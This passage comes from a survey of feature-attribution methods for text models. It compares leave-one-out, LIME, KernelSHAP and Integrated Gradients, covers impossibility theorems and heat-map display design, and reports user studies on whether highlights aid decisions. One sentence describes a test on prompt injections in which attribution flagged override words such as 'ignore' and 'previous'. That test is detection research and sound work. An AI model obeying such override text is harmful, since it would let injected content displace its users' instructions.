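In a more recent comparison, Delaunay (2026) explained the outputs of Tev1-0.8B, a decision model with 0.8 billion parameters, for 100 texts. Some were sentence pairs, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other, and the rest were medical notes that a program assembled from templates. For each kind of text, the model either chose among three labels or answered yes or no. The table gives the average comprehensiveness when the test deletes words.

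| Ranking | Sentence pairs, three labels | Sentence pairs, yes or no | Medical notes, three labels | Medical notes, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.466 | 0.433 | 0.382 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.569 | 0.464 | 0.455 |
| KernelSHAP on probabilities | 0.658 | 0.563 | 0.453 | 0.422 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.497 | 0.446 | 0.445 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.156 | 0.056 | 0.052 |

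All four methods did far better than a random ranking, but leave-one-out came last among them every time and also had the worst deletion areas. This fits the circularity described above, because most of the average comes from removing many words at once, which is also how LIME and KernelSHAP got their scores.

Delaunay concludes that these methods consistently beat leave-one-out on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion, but the sufficiency results are less consistent. On sentence pairs with three labels, leave-one-out scored 0.277, better than LIME (0.289) and log-odds KernelSHAP (0.287). Leave-one-out also had the best insertion areas on sentence pairs, 0.790 and 0.854, so which method ranks first depends on the curve used, as it did for "film not good".

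When the test measured the drop in log-odds, KernelSHAP with log-odds as its target beat the version targeting probabilities in only two of the four settings on this model. Across four models combined, the log-odds version had a statistically significant advantage on that measure, but the two versions did not differ significantly when the test measured the drop in probability.

Some sufficiency values on the medical notes were negative, as low as −0.124, meaning that the model was more confident when given only the top words than when given the whole note. Delaunay attributes this to neutral sentences diluting the model's certainty. But Hase and colleagues also found that BERT was more confident on fragments, so the model may simply be overconfident when it reads a few disconnected words.

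### Deletion or a mask, words or subwords

Delaunay repeated the removal tests with a mask placeholder in place of each removed word. The models in the study had never seen this symbol during pretraining. These are the results for sentence pairs with three labels:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness with deletion | Comprehensiveness with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
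| KernelSHAP on probabilities | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 0.664 | 0.598 |
| Random | 0.195 | 0.297 |

The mask lowered the results of all four methods but raised that of the random ranking, whose comprehensiveness also rose in the other three settings. Masking unimportant words apparently disturbs the model in a way that deleting them does not. Log-odds KernelSHAP's lead over the random ranking shrank from 0.469 to 0.301, which a reader would miss if the table left out the last row. Deletion is therefore the better choice for this model, but this conclusion does not apply to models like BERT, whose pretraining includes a mask token.

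Scoring subwords instead of words made almost no difference. Delaunay reports that the results stayed within 0.03, and that comprehensiveness with deletion changed by at most 0.02 across the four methods. Sufficiency changed slightly more in a few cases. Explanations of short texts like these can therefore use whole words, which are easier to read, without losing much on the removal tests.

### When leave-one-out matches the evidence best

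The program that wrote the medical notes recorded which sentences contained the clinical evidence for the label, such as very low blood pressure, and which were alarming but irrelevant, such as a remark that the family was worried. Delaunay used this record for a different kind of check, counting how many of the top-ranked words came from the evidence sentences in notes that the model had classified correctly.

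| Ranking | Top words from the clinical evidence | Top words that also had human highlights, in sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 55–56% | 58–59% |
| LIME | 50–52% | 55–58% |
| KernelSHAP on probabilities | 48–49% | 53–57% |
| KernelSHAP on log-odds | 48–49% | 55–57% |
| Random | 33–34% | 22% |

Leave-one-out, the weakest of the four on comprehensiveness, came first on both counts. Delaunay suggests that most notes contain only one or two pieces of evidence, so deleting a key word has a direct effect, whereas Shapley values divide the credit among words that occur together. Leave-one-out also came first in a test on prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. With a 9-billion-parameter model, 32.8% of its top words were command words such as "ignore" and "previous", compared with 22.8% for log-odds KernelSHAP and 8.7% for the probability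 version.

This result shows that a method's rank on comprehensiveness is no guide to whether it will point a doctor or a security analyst to the right sentence. It does not show that leave-one-out is the most faithful method, because the records only identify the sentences that should determine the label. The model may have used other words, even when its answer was correct, and the small model labelled only 64% of the medical notes correctly when it had three options.

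### Whether highlights show where an answer came from

Chatbot users often want to know whether an answer came from the supplied document or from the model's memory, and Sun and colleagues built a benchmark around this question. In one example, the question is where the football club Newport County has its headquarters. The answer in the model's memory is "Newport", but the supplied text gives "Ankara". If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the text, and a good explanation should highlight that text.

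The benchmark contains texts that contradict the model's memory, irrelevant texts that mention a different possible answer, and pairs of texts that compete with each other. Sun and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and four ways of scoring tokens:

- replacing each token with padding
- Integrated Gradients
- the attention weights of one head in the last layer
- MechLight, their own method, which finds the attention head that most favours the given answer over its rival and shows that head's attention weights.

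They then measured how much seeing only the five highest scores in the text would reduce someone's uncertainty about the source. With one contradicting text, replacing tokens typically removed 19.8% of the uncertainty and MechLight 16.5%, while Integrated Gradients and the last-layer attention head removed about 9%. With two competing texts, replacing tokens removed 17.9% and MechLight 24.9%, the best result, which still left three-quarters of the uncertainty.

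MechLight had some advantage because it has access to the rival answer, while the other methods explain only the answer that the model gave. Experiments by Yin and Neubig suggest that contrasting the model's answer with a rival can improve other methods too.

Sun and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients and attention provide no value for showing which source a model used. Integrated Gradients was better at locating the answer itself, which they measured as 1 divided by the rank of the answer token (1 for first place, 0.1 for tenth). With one contradicting text, the median was 0.345 for MechLight, 0.310 for Integrated Gradients and 0.175 for replacing tokens. Integrated Gradients may therefore rank the word "Ankara" highly in the text without showing whether the model took the answer from there.

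All the methods did worse on long texts, and all were biased by a passage's position. When two long passages competed, Integrated Gradients and token replacement tended to favour the later one, and the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. The bias remained after the researchers swapped the passages. They could not tell how much of it comes from the methods and how much from the models, which may draw more on certain positions. But the methods favour opposite positions on the same models, so at least some of them must be misleading.

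Sun and colleagues examined 50 failures from each dataset and often found high scores on punctuation, on words next to the answer, or on question words such as "who". Their paper is unclear on whether removal tests would have predicted these failures. They call the poor results of Integrated Gradients and attention surprising because both methods do well on faithfulness tests, but later say the results confirm a link between faithfulness and usefulness.

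### Finding the example that settles a rule

Ye and colleagues also used tasks where it is known in advance which part of the prompt should score highly, because one example decides between two rules. In the letter task, "a a b a" leads to "b", which could mean "pick the third letter" or "pick the odd one out". They explained the correct answers of six models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and checked whether the decisive example was among the two with the highest scores. With ten examples, guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

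Removing one example at a time generally worked best, but Ye and colleagues concede that the test design favours this method, because the tasks are meant to be unsolvable without the decisive example. Among the gradient methods, scoring by the size of the plain gradient usually worked best and Integrated Gradients worked worst. They suggest that the path from a baseline makes little sense here, because a half-formed prompt no longer describes the same task. For Gemma 2 2B, a baseline of zeros was consistently better than one of padding tokens, but neither made Integrated Gradients competitive.

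Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models. Asking the model to name the most informative example worked better on larger models, but got worse as the number of examples grew. On three of the tasks, no method was reliable.

Removal itself often failed. On the letter task with Gemma 2 2B, it put the decisive example in the top two only 58.2% of the time. To find out why, Ye and colleagues deleted that example. The model was still right 98% of the time when "pick the third letter" was the correct rule, but only 0.5% of the time when the rule was "pick the odd one out". The model was already biased toward the third-letter rule, so it could answer correctly without the example in the half of cases where that rule applied. In a task where the model had a weaker bias, removal succeeded 93.1% of the time.

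In these cases the low score is arguably correct and the benchmark is wrong, because the supposedly decisive example made no difference to the answer. The same problem arises when a model has already learned what a passage says. A test with a known answer is reliable only to the extent that its designers are right about what the model needs.

### Why methods disagree

Bastings and colleagues point out that attribution methods can give surprisingly different results for the same model and input. In an example from Delaunay, the model predicted with a probability of 0.968 that a patient needed immediate care. The note describes a woman who has been "seizing continuously" and has very low blood pressure, and mentions that a relative insists she be seen first.

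| Word | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| seizing | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| emergency | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| insists | not in the top five | −0.01 | 0.05 |

All three rank the same word as most important. They differ on "emergency", which comes from the stock phrase "presents to the emergency department", and on whether the relative's insistence counted for or against immediate care.

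Part of such a disagreement can be legitimate. Leave-one-out and Shapley values measure different quantities, so for the log-odds of "positive" in "not good", leave-one-out correctly gives "good" a score of −1 and Shapley correctly gives it +0.5. The average of the two, −0.25, measures neither quantity.

Noise also accounts for part of the disagreement between methods. Delaunay compared KernelSHAP rankings from 512 coalitions with rankings from 1,024, using ten texts. The rank correlation was 0.84 for three labels and 0.81 for yes-or-no answers. For LIME, it was 0.79 and 0.78. When rankings from the same method differ this much, a similar difference between two methods may be only noise. It is therefore sensible to measure the noise in each method before comparing them.

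Agreement between attribution methods is also weak evidence that their scores describe the model. LIME and KernelSHAP both fit a linear model to the original model's outputs on texts with missing words. If the original model handles such texts badly, both methods will be wrong in the same way.

Explanations can also differ because the models being explained differ. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. Suppose training can produce two equally good classifiers, one relying more on "customer" and the other more on "service". A faithful ranking puts "customer" first for one classifier and "service" first for the other. A stable ranking is the same for both, and a complete ranking puts one of the two words first. No ranking can meet all three requirements. Calling the words tied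 would avoid the contradiction but give up completeness. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a limit that applies even to a single model with exact scores. They ask whether a user can tell from a feature's score how the model would respond if that feature changed. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

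- The feature can take a range of values around its present one, and the baseline includes values outside that range.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions made of straight pieces, as networks with ReLU units are.
- The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline. In addition, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

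SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy the last assumption. Under these conditions, any rule for judging the model's behaviour from the score alone obeys

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the probability of not reporting it when it is absent, each taken for the model where it is lowest. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which reaches the limit, so no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing.

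For example, a classifier might have one engineered feature, the number of exclamation marks in a review. If a review contains three and the baseline is zero, the feature's score is f(3) − f(0), where f is the classifier's output, because the scores must add up to the difference between those two outputs. The classifier's output for any other number of exclamation marks doesn't affect the score.

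| Number of exclamation marks | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Score at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds from model A | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.33 | +1 |
| Log-odds from model B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

A fourth exclamation mark raises model A's output and lowers model B's, but the feature gets a score of +1 in both models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such a pair of models exists for any two local behaviours a user wants to tell apart. Conversely, two models that behave identically around the input can get any two scores, because the score also depends on how the model behaves at the baseline, far from the input.

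The guarantee concerns the worst case, so SHAP may still be useful on some real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. They proved that, for a simple family of curves with random coefficients, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, none of which contained text. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method worked well on images.

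The theorem does not cover features with only two values, such as a word that is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the same proof would work for features with more than a few distinct values, and a position that could hold any of 50,000 tokens is such a feature. A similar problem still arises for words that are either present or absent, since an AND rule and an OR rule can give two words the same Shapley values.

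### What remains possible

The theorem leaves several ways to get a reliable answer. If the model is linear, the scores determine its behaviour completely. If the question is about a tiny change to the input, the gradient measures its effect on the output. For a larger change, the user can edit the input and run the model again.

Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose that the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in a feature, and that the user wants to detect any change greater than ε when the feature moves by up to δ. Testing n random values never raises a false alarm, and it finds a change of this kind with a probability of at least

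1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs give a probability of 92% for one feature. The number of runs grows exponentially when several features can change together, and is about 20,000 for ten features.

Answering a specific question about a text often takes less computation than scoring all its words. For example, running the model once without "not" shows whether the label changes. The scores are still useful for deciding which of several hundred words to test first.

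### A minimum set of checks

Each check below can expose a particular error, but passing them all does not prove that a set of scores is faithful. The first five checks apply to a single explanation, while the others need to be done only once for each combination of model and method.

| Check | Failure that it detects |
|---|---|
| Compare the sum of the scores with the actual change in the target, if the method promises that they match | Too few steps in Integrated Gradients, or a programming error |
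| Repeat the calculation with a different random seed, then with twice as many samples | Scores that are mostly sampling noise |
| Delete the top words one at a time and together, and compare the result with deleting random words | Scores that do not predict what the model does |
| Repeat those removals with a different replacement | An effect of the placeholder mistaken for an effect of the word |
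| Score the text with a method from another family | Conclusions that depend on one method's assumptions |
| Give the classifier random weights, as Zafar and colleagues did, and score the text again | Scores that depend on the text but not on what the classifier has learned |
| Plant a word that determines the answer, confirm that the model uses it, and see where it ranks | A method or configuration that misses even obvious evidence |
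| Swap the order of the passages in a long prompt | Scores that follow position instead of content |
| Retrain the model from a different starting point, if possible | An explanation that holds for one trained model but not for the task |

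## Showing the scores to a reader

Accurate scores can still mislead people if the display distorts them. For "not good", the Shapley values are −2 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", measured in the log-odds of "positive". A display can list these numbers or colour the words, perhaps with dark red behind "not" and pale green behind "good".

### Numbers, colours and scales

A list gives exact values, but readers have to find each word in the text to see its context. Colouring the words in place saves them that work. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose this format for their experiments on human decisions. Coloured text also takes up little space on a phone. However, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* that it shows only a rough scale from less to more.

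Signed scores need two colours, with white for zero. If one colour showed only the size of the scores, readers couldn't see that "not" and "good" push the output in opposite directions. Scores without a sign, such as L2 norms, should have a single neutral colour, because red would suggest evidence against the label. The legend must also name the target, since "not" is red when the target is "positive" and green when it is "negative". Many colour-blind people cannot tell red from green, so blue and orange are a safer pair.

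The next choice is which score gets the strongest colour. Suppose the small sentiment model also gives "long" a weight of −0.1 and "film" a weight of −0.02. For the review "long film", the log-odds are −0.12 and the probability of "positive" is 0.47, so the two labels are almost equally likely. The table shows how strong each word's colour is under two rules. The first gives the strongest colour to the largest score in each text, and the second gives it to a score of 2 in every text.

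| Text | Word | Score | Colour scaled within the text | Colour on a shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | not | −2 | 100% red | 100% red |
| not good | good | +0.5 | 25% green | 25% green |
| long film | long | −0.1 | 100% red | 5% red |
| long film | film | −0.02 | 20% red | 1% red |

Scaling within the text gives "long" the same full red as "not", although its score is a twentieth of the size. This works for comparing words in one text, but anyone looking through several reviews needs the shared scale. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) describes a user study with a shared scale, in which every SHAP value was divided by the largest in the data, 0.405, to use the full range of colour. Without a legend, readers cannot know that the darkest shade stands for 0.405 and not for a much larger effect.

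Many displays highlight only some of the words. A display that highlights the top five words will do so even when every score is close to zero. A fixed threshold avoids this but can hide evidence spread across many words. If one word scores −0.6 and 24 others score −0.1 each, a threshold of 0.5 highlights only the first word, which accounts for just 20% of the total of −3.

A threshold can also hide evidence against the label. In one example from Bansal and colleagues, the model wrongly recommended "positive" for a book review with 62.7% confidence. A display that highlighted only the most positive sentence could lead people to stop reading there and miss the negative ending. It therefore helps to state the sums of the hidden positive and hidden negative scores separately, because they could cancel to zero in a single total.

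### How readers misjudge the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people read a heat map as intended. They showed 50 online workers 150 short review sentences with red shading behind the words and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each sentence had been to the model. The shading was random, so any link between a word's length and its rating had to come from the readers. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of the colour from that of other factors.

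They repeated the study in German with a fact-checking task, and again in English with Integrated Gradients scores instead of random ones. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

| Factor | English, random scores (7,500 ratings) | German, random scores (3,750 ratings) | English, Integrated Gradients (9,000 ratings) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
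| Length of the word | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Length of the sentence | Yes | Yes | No |
| How many sentences the person had already rated | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the colour within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |

In the first study, colour affected ratings by far the most, so the heat map conveyed most of what it should. But ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters, probably because longer words have a larger coloured area. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings. Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings, which suggests that people partly rated how important the words seemed to them. One participant gave a full stop only a 3, despite its red shading, because it seemed unlikely to matter.

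Some participants also mistook very pale shades for no colour at all, and one concluded that the model "probably didn't even notice" a surname. This is a drawback of the shared scale, which leaves many words nearly white.

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the third study. The first used the original study to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words to reduce the predicted error. For "Great people!", this removed 94.9% of the predicted error. With real readers, it stopped ratings from drifting over the session, but word length still distorted them in a different way. The second remedy replaced the colours with a bar above each word, which removed the effect of word length. Neither remedy removed most of the other effects.

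Bars are a better choice than corrected colours because their height stays proportional to the score. A corrected colour no longer matches the score, and the correction depends on estimates from one group of readers.

People's ratings of a word also depend on the colours of the words around it. Jacovi and colleagues asked 100 people to rate words in Wikipedia sentences, for example "York" in "New York". With random scores, a strong colour on the left-hand word of a phrase tended to raise the rating of the next word, while a strong colour on an unrelated neighbour tended to lower it. With SHAP scores, the effect within phrases came from the right-hand neighbour instead, so the direction is uncertain. The influence of neighbouring colours is another reason to show a separate score for a phrase such as "not good".

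### Highlights as reasons or summaries

Even a reader who judges every shade correctly can misunderstand what the highlighting means. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that people interpret highlighted text as if a person had marked it for a purpose. They may read it as a summary and assume that the model picked out the important words, then decided from those words alone. Or they may read it as a set of reasons and assume that the model decided first, then marked the words that support its decision.

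The model processes the whole text, including the words with low scores, and a high score for "not" doesn't mean that the model considered the word a good reason for its output.

Jacovi and Goldberg developed the argument for a different type of system, in which one network selects words and a second network classifies the text from only those words. The first network can make the decision itself and pass on a word that signals that decision, so the highlight may not be a true summary, even though the design seems to guarantee one. In their example, only the word "nice" is highlighted in a long, mixed review of a book holder. A customer could not tell from the highlight whether the product's sturdiness had affected the verdict.

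They also trained a classifier on the positions of the highlights alone, without the words. For one such system, the classifier correctly predicted the verdict on film reviews 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The positions therefore contained information about the verdict that no reader would think to look for, though this doesn't prove that the second network used it.

One proposed remedy is to classify the full text first, then select words and check that the model gives the same label for those words alone. Anyone can add this check to an attribution display. In the small sentiment model, "not" alone gives "negative" a probability of 0.62, compared with 0.82 for "not good". The display can therefore report that "not" is enough for the label, though with less confidence, but the check doesn't show that "good" had no effect on the model's output.

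### Labels that nobody can read

Displays for Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew have had a more basic fault. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, found that SHAP and LIME charts for these right-to-left languages had correct scores next to unreadable words. The fault was in Matplotlib, the software that draws the charts, and it had three parts:

- The letters appeared in reverse order.
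- Letters that should join, as they do in Arabic, Persian and Urdu, appeared separately.
- The layout of the chart still ran from left to right.

To measure the damage, Zia and Malik drew 200 words per language as chart labels and had a text-recognition program read them back. The character error rate is the number of single-letter corrections needed to recover the word, divided by its length. A rate of 0 means perfect recovery, and a rate near 1 means almost none of the word was recovered. They tested Matplotlib 3.10.8 and version 3.11.0, which came out in June 2026 with a new system for drawing text.

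| Language | Default, 3.10.8 | Common workaround, 3.10.8 | Default, 3.11.0 | Common workaround, 3.11.0 | SHAP-RTL, both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.820 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.839 | 0.013 |
| Persian | 0.838 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.815 | 0.009 |
| Hebrew | 0.842 | 0.131 | 0.147 | 0.838 | 0.136 |
| Urdu | 0.979 | 0.998 | 0.344 | 0.981 | 0.361 |

The common workaround joins and reverses the letters before Matplotlib draws them. It failed for Urdu because the Urdu font lacks the ready-joined characters that the workaround inserts. In the new version of Matplotlib, it fails for all four languages without an error message, because Matplotlib now reverses the text a second time.

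SHAP-RTL, Zia and Malik's correction, draws each label as an image in a font suited to the language and leaves the scores unchanged. The remaining errors for Urdu and Hebrew come mostly from the recognition program, which made similar or larger errors on correct reference images. On this measure the new Matplotlib does about as well without the package, so the simplest fix for most users is to upgrade and remove the workaround. SHAP-RTL still helps people with older versions and selects the script style that Urdu readers expect, but screen readers cannot read its image labels, and it does not fix the left-to-right layout. Zia and Malik require whole words as units, because a fragment of an Arabic-script word has no correct form on its own, and they have not tested the charts with native readers.

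### Whether highlights improve decisions

Early studies seemed to show that highlights help people decide. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the model in those studies was far more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. Anything that made people agree with the model more often would have raised their accuracy, whether or not they understood the model.

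Bansal and colleagues therefore chose texts on which the model was about as accurate as people. About 100 people in each group judged the sentiment of 50 beer reviews. The model was right 84% of the time, and people working alone were right 82% of the time. Those who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%, and those who also saw LIME highlights reached 88%, not a statistically significant difference. The overall result was the same for book reviews and for law-school admission questions, though the explanations for the law-school questions were written sentences.

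On the beer reviews, highlights made people more likely to accept the model's answer. This raised their accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, which the average doesn't show. On the book reviews, however, highlights raised accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because its mistakes there were easy to spot. Highlighting the evidence for both labels made people more cautious when the model had low confidence, but it didn't improve their accuracy overall. Highlights chosen by a human expert didn't help significantly either, so better attribution scores alone would probably not have changed the result.

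Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, reanalysed this experiment and a separate study of fake hotel reviews. On the hotel reviews, LIME heat maps raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and heat maps with random highlighting raised it by 7. The 95% confidence intervals overlap (7 to 13 and 3 to 10 points), so there is little evidence that the choice of highlighted words mattered. On the sentiment tasks, the effects ranged from −2 to +1 points.

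Guo and colleagues prove that a perfectly rational reader who has the text and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation calculated from them, because it adds no information. Highlights can therefore help real people only by getting them to use information they would otherwise miss. People were poor at spotting fake reviews but already good at judging sentiment, so highlights could do little to improve their sentiment judgments. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations to find out whether there is room for improvement. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found no significant benefit from adding explanations.

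Readers tend to prefer written explanations to word highlights. Naveed and colleagues had 166 people compare highlights from relevance propagation with explanations written by a language model, again for fake reviews. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, trust and support for decisions. Real and fake reviews use much the same words, so single highlighted words are little help in this task.

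However, the language model was instructed to judge the review itself, using clues that people had mentioned in interviews, and then to write a "convincing, trustworthy" explanation, so it didn't describe the classifier's calculation. One explanation called it a contradiction that the reviewer had bought the toy for a daughter's Christmas and a son's birthday, although a parent could easily do both. The ratings are evidence that the explanations were plausible, but not that they were faithful to the classifier's calculation.

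Persuasive text carries the same risk as highlights. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations made people rely more on the model without making them more accurate. Reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones.

A compromise is to keep the scores and add a written explanation. The tool in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) gives a language model the heat map and an automatically generated list of the most influential tokens, then checks whether the model's text is faithful. SHAP-RTL has a similar feature, which Zia and Malik have not yet evaluated.

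### What to state beside the scores

Calderon and Reichart distinguish between computing SHAP values, which is only a method, and explaining a model, which includes showing the values with guidance on how to read them. The guidance for "not good" fits in a small table.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Target | Log-odds of "positive": −1.5 for this text, 0 for an empty one (probabilities 0.18 and 0.50) |
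| Units | Words |
| Absent words | Deleted |
| Method | Exact Shapley values from all four versions of the text |
| Scores | "not" −2, "good" +0.5; the whole phrase −1.5 |
| Colours | Red lowers the log-odds and green raises them; full colour means 2 in every text; no words hidden |
| Test result | Deleting "not" raises the log-odds by 3.5; deleting "good" raises them by 1 |

The last row is needed because readers who see green behind "good" could expect that deleting the word would lower the log-odds. For a longer text, this row could compare deleting the top words with deleting random ones. If the scores come from sampling, the row should also show how much they varied between runs.
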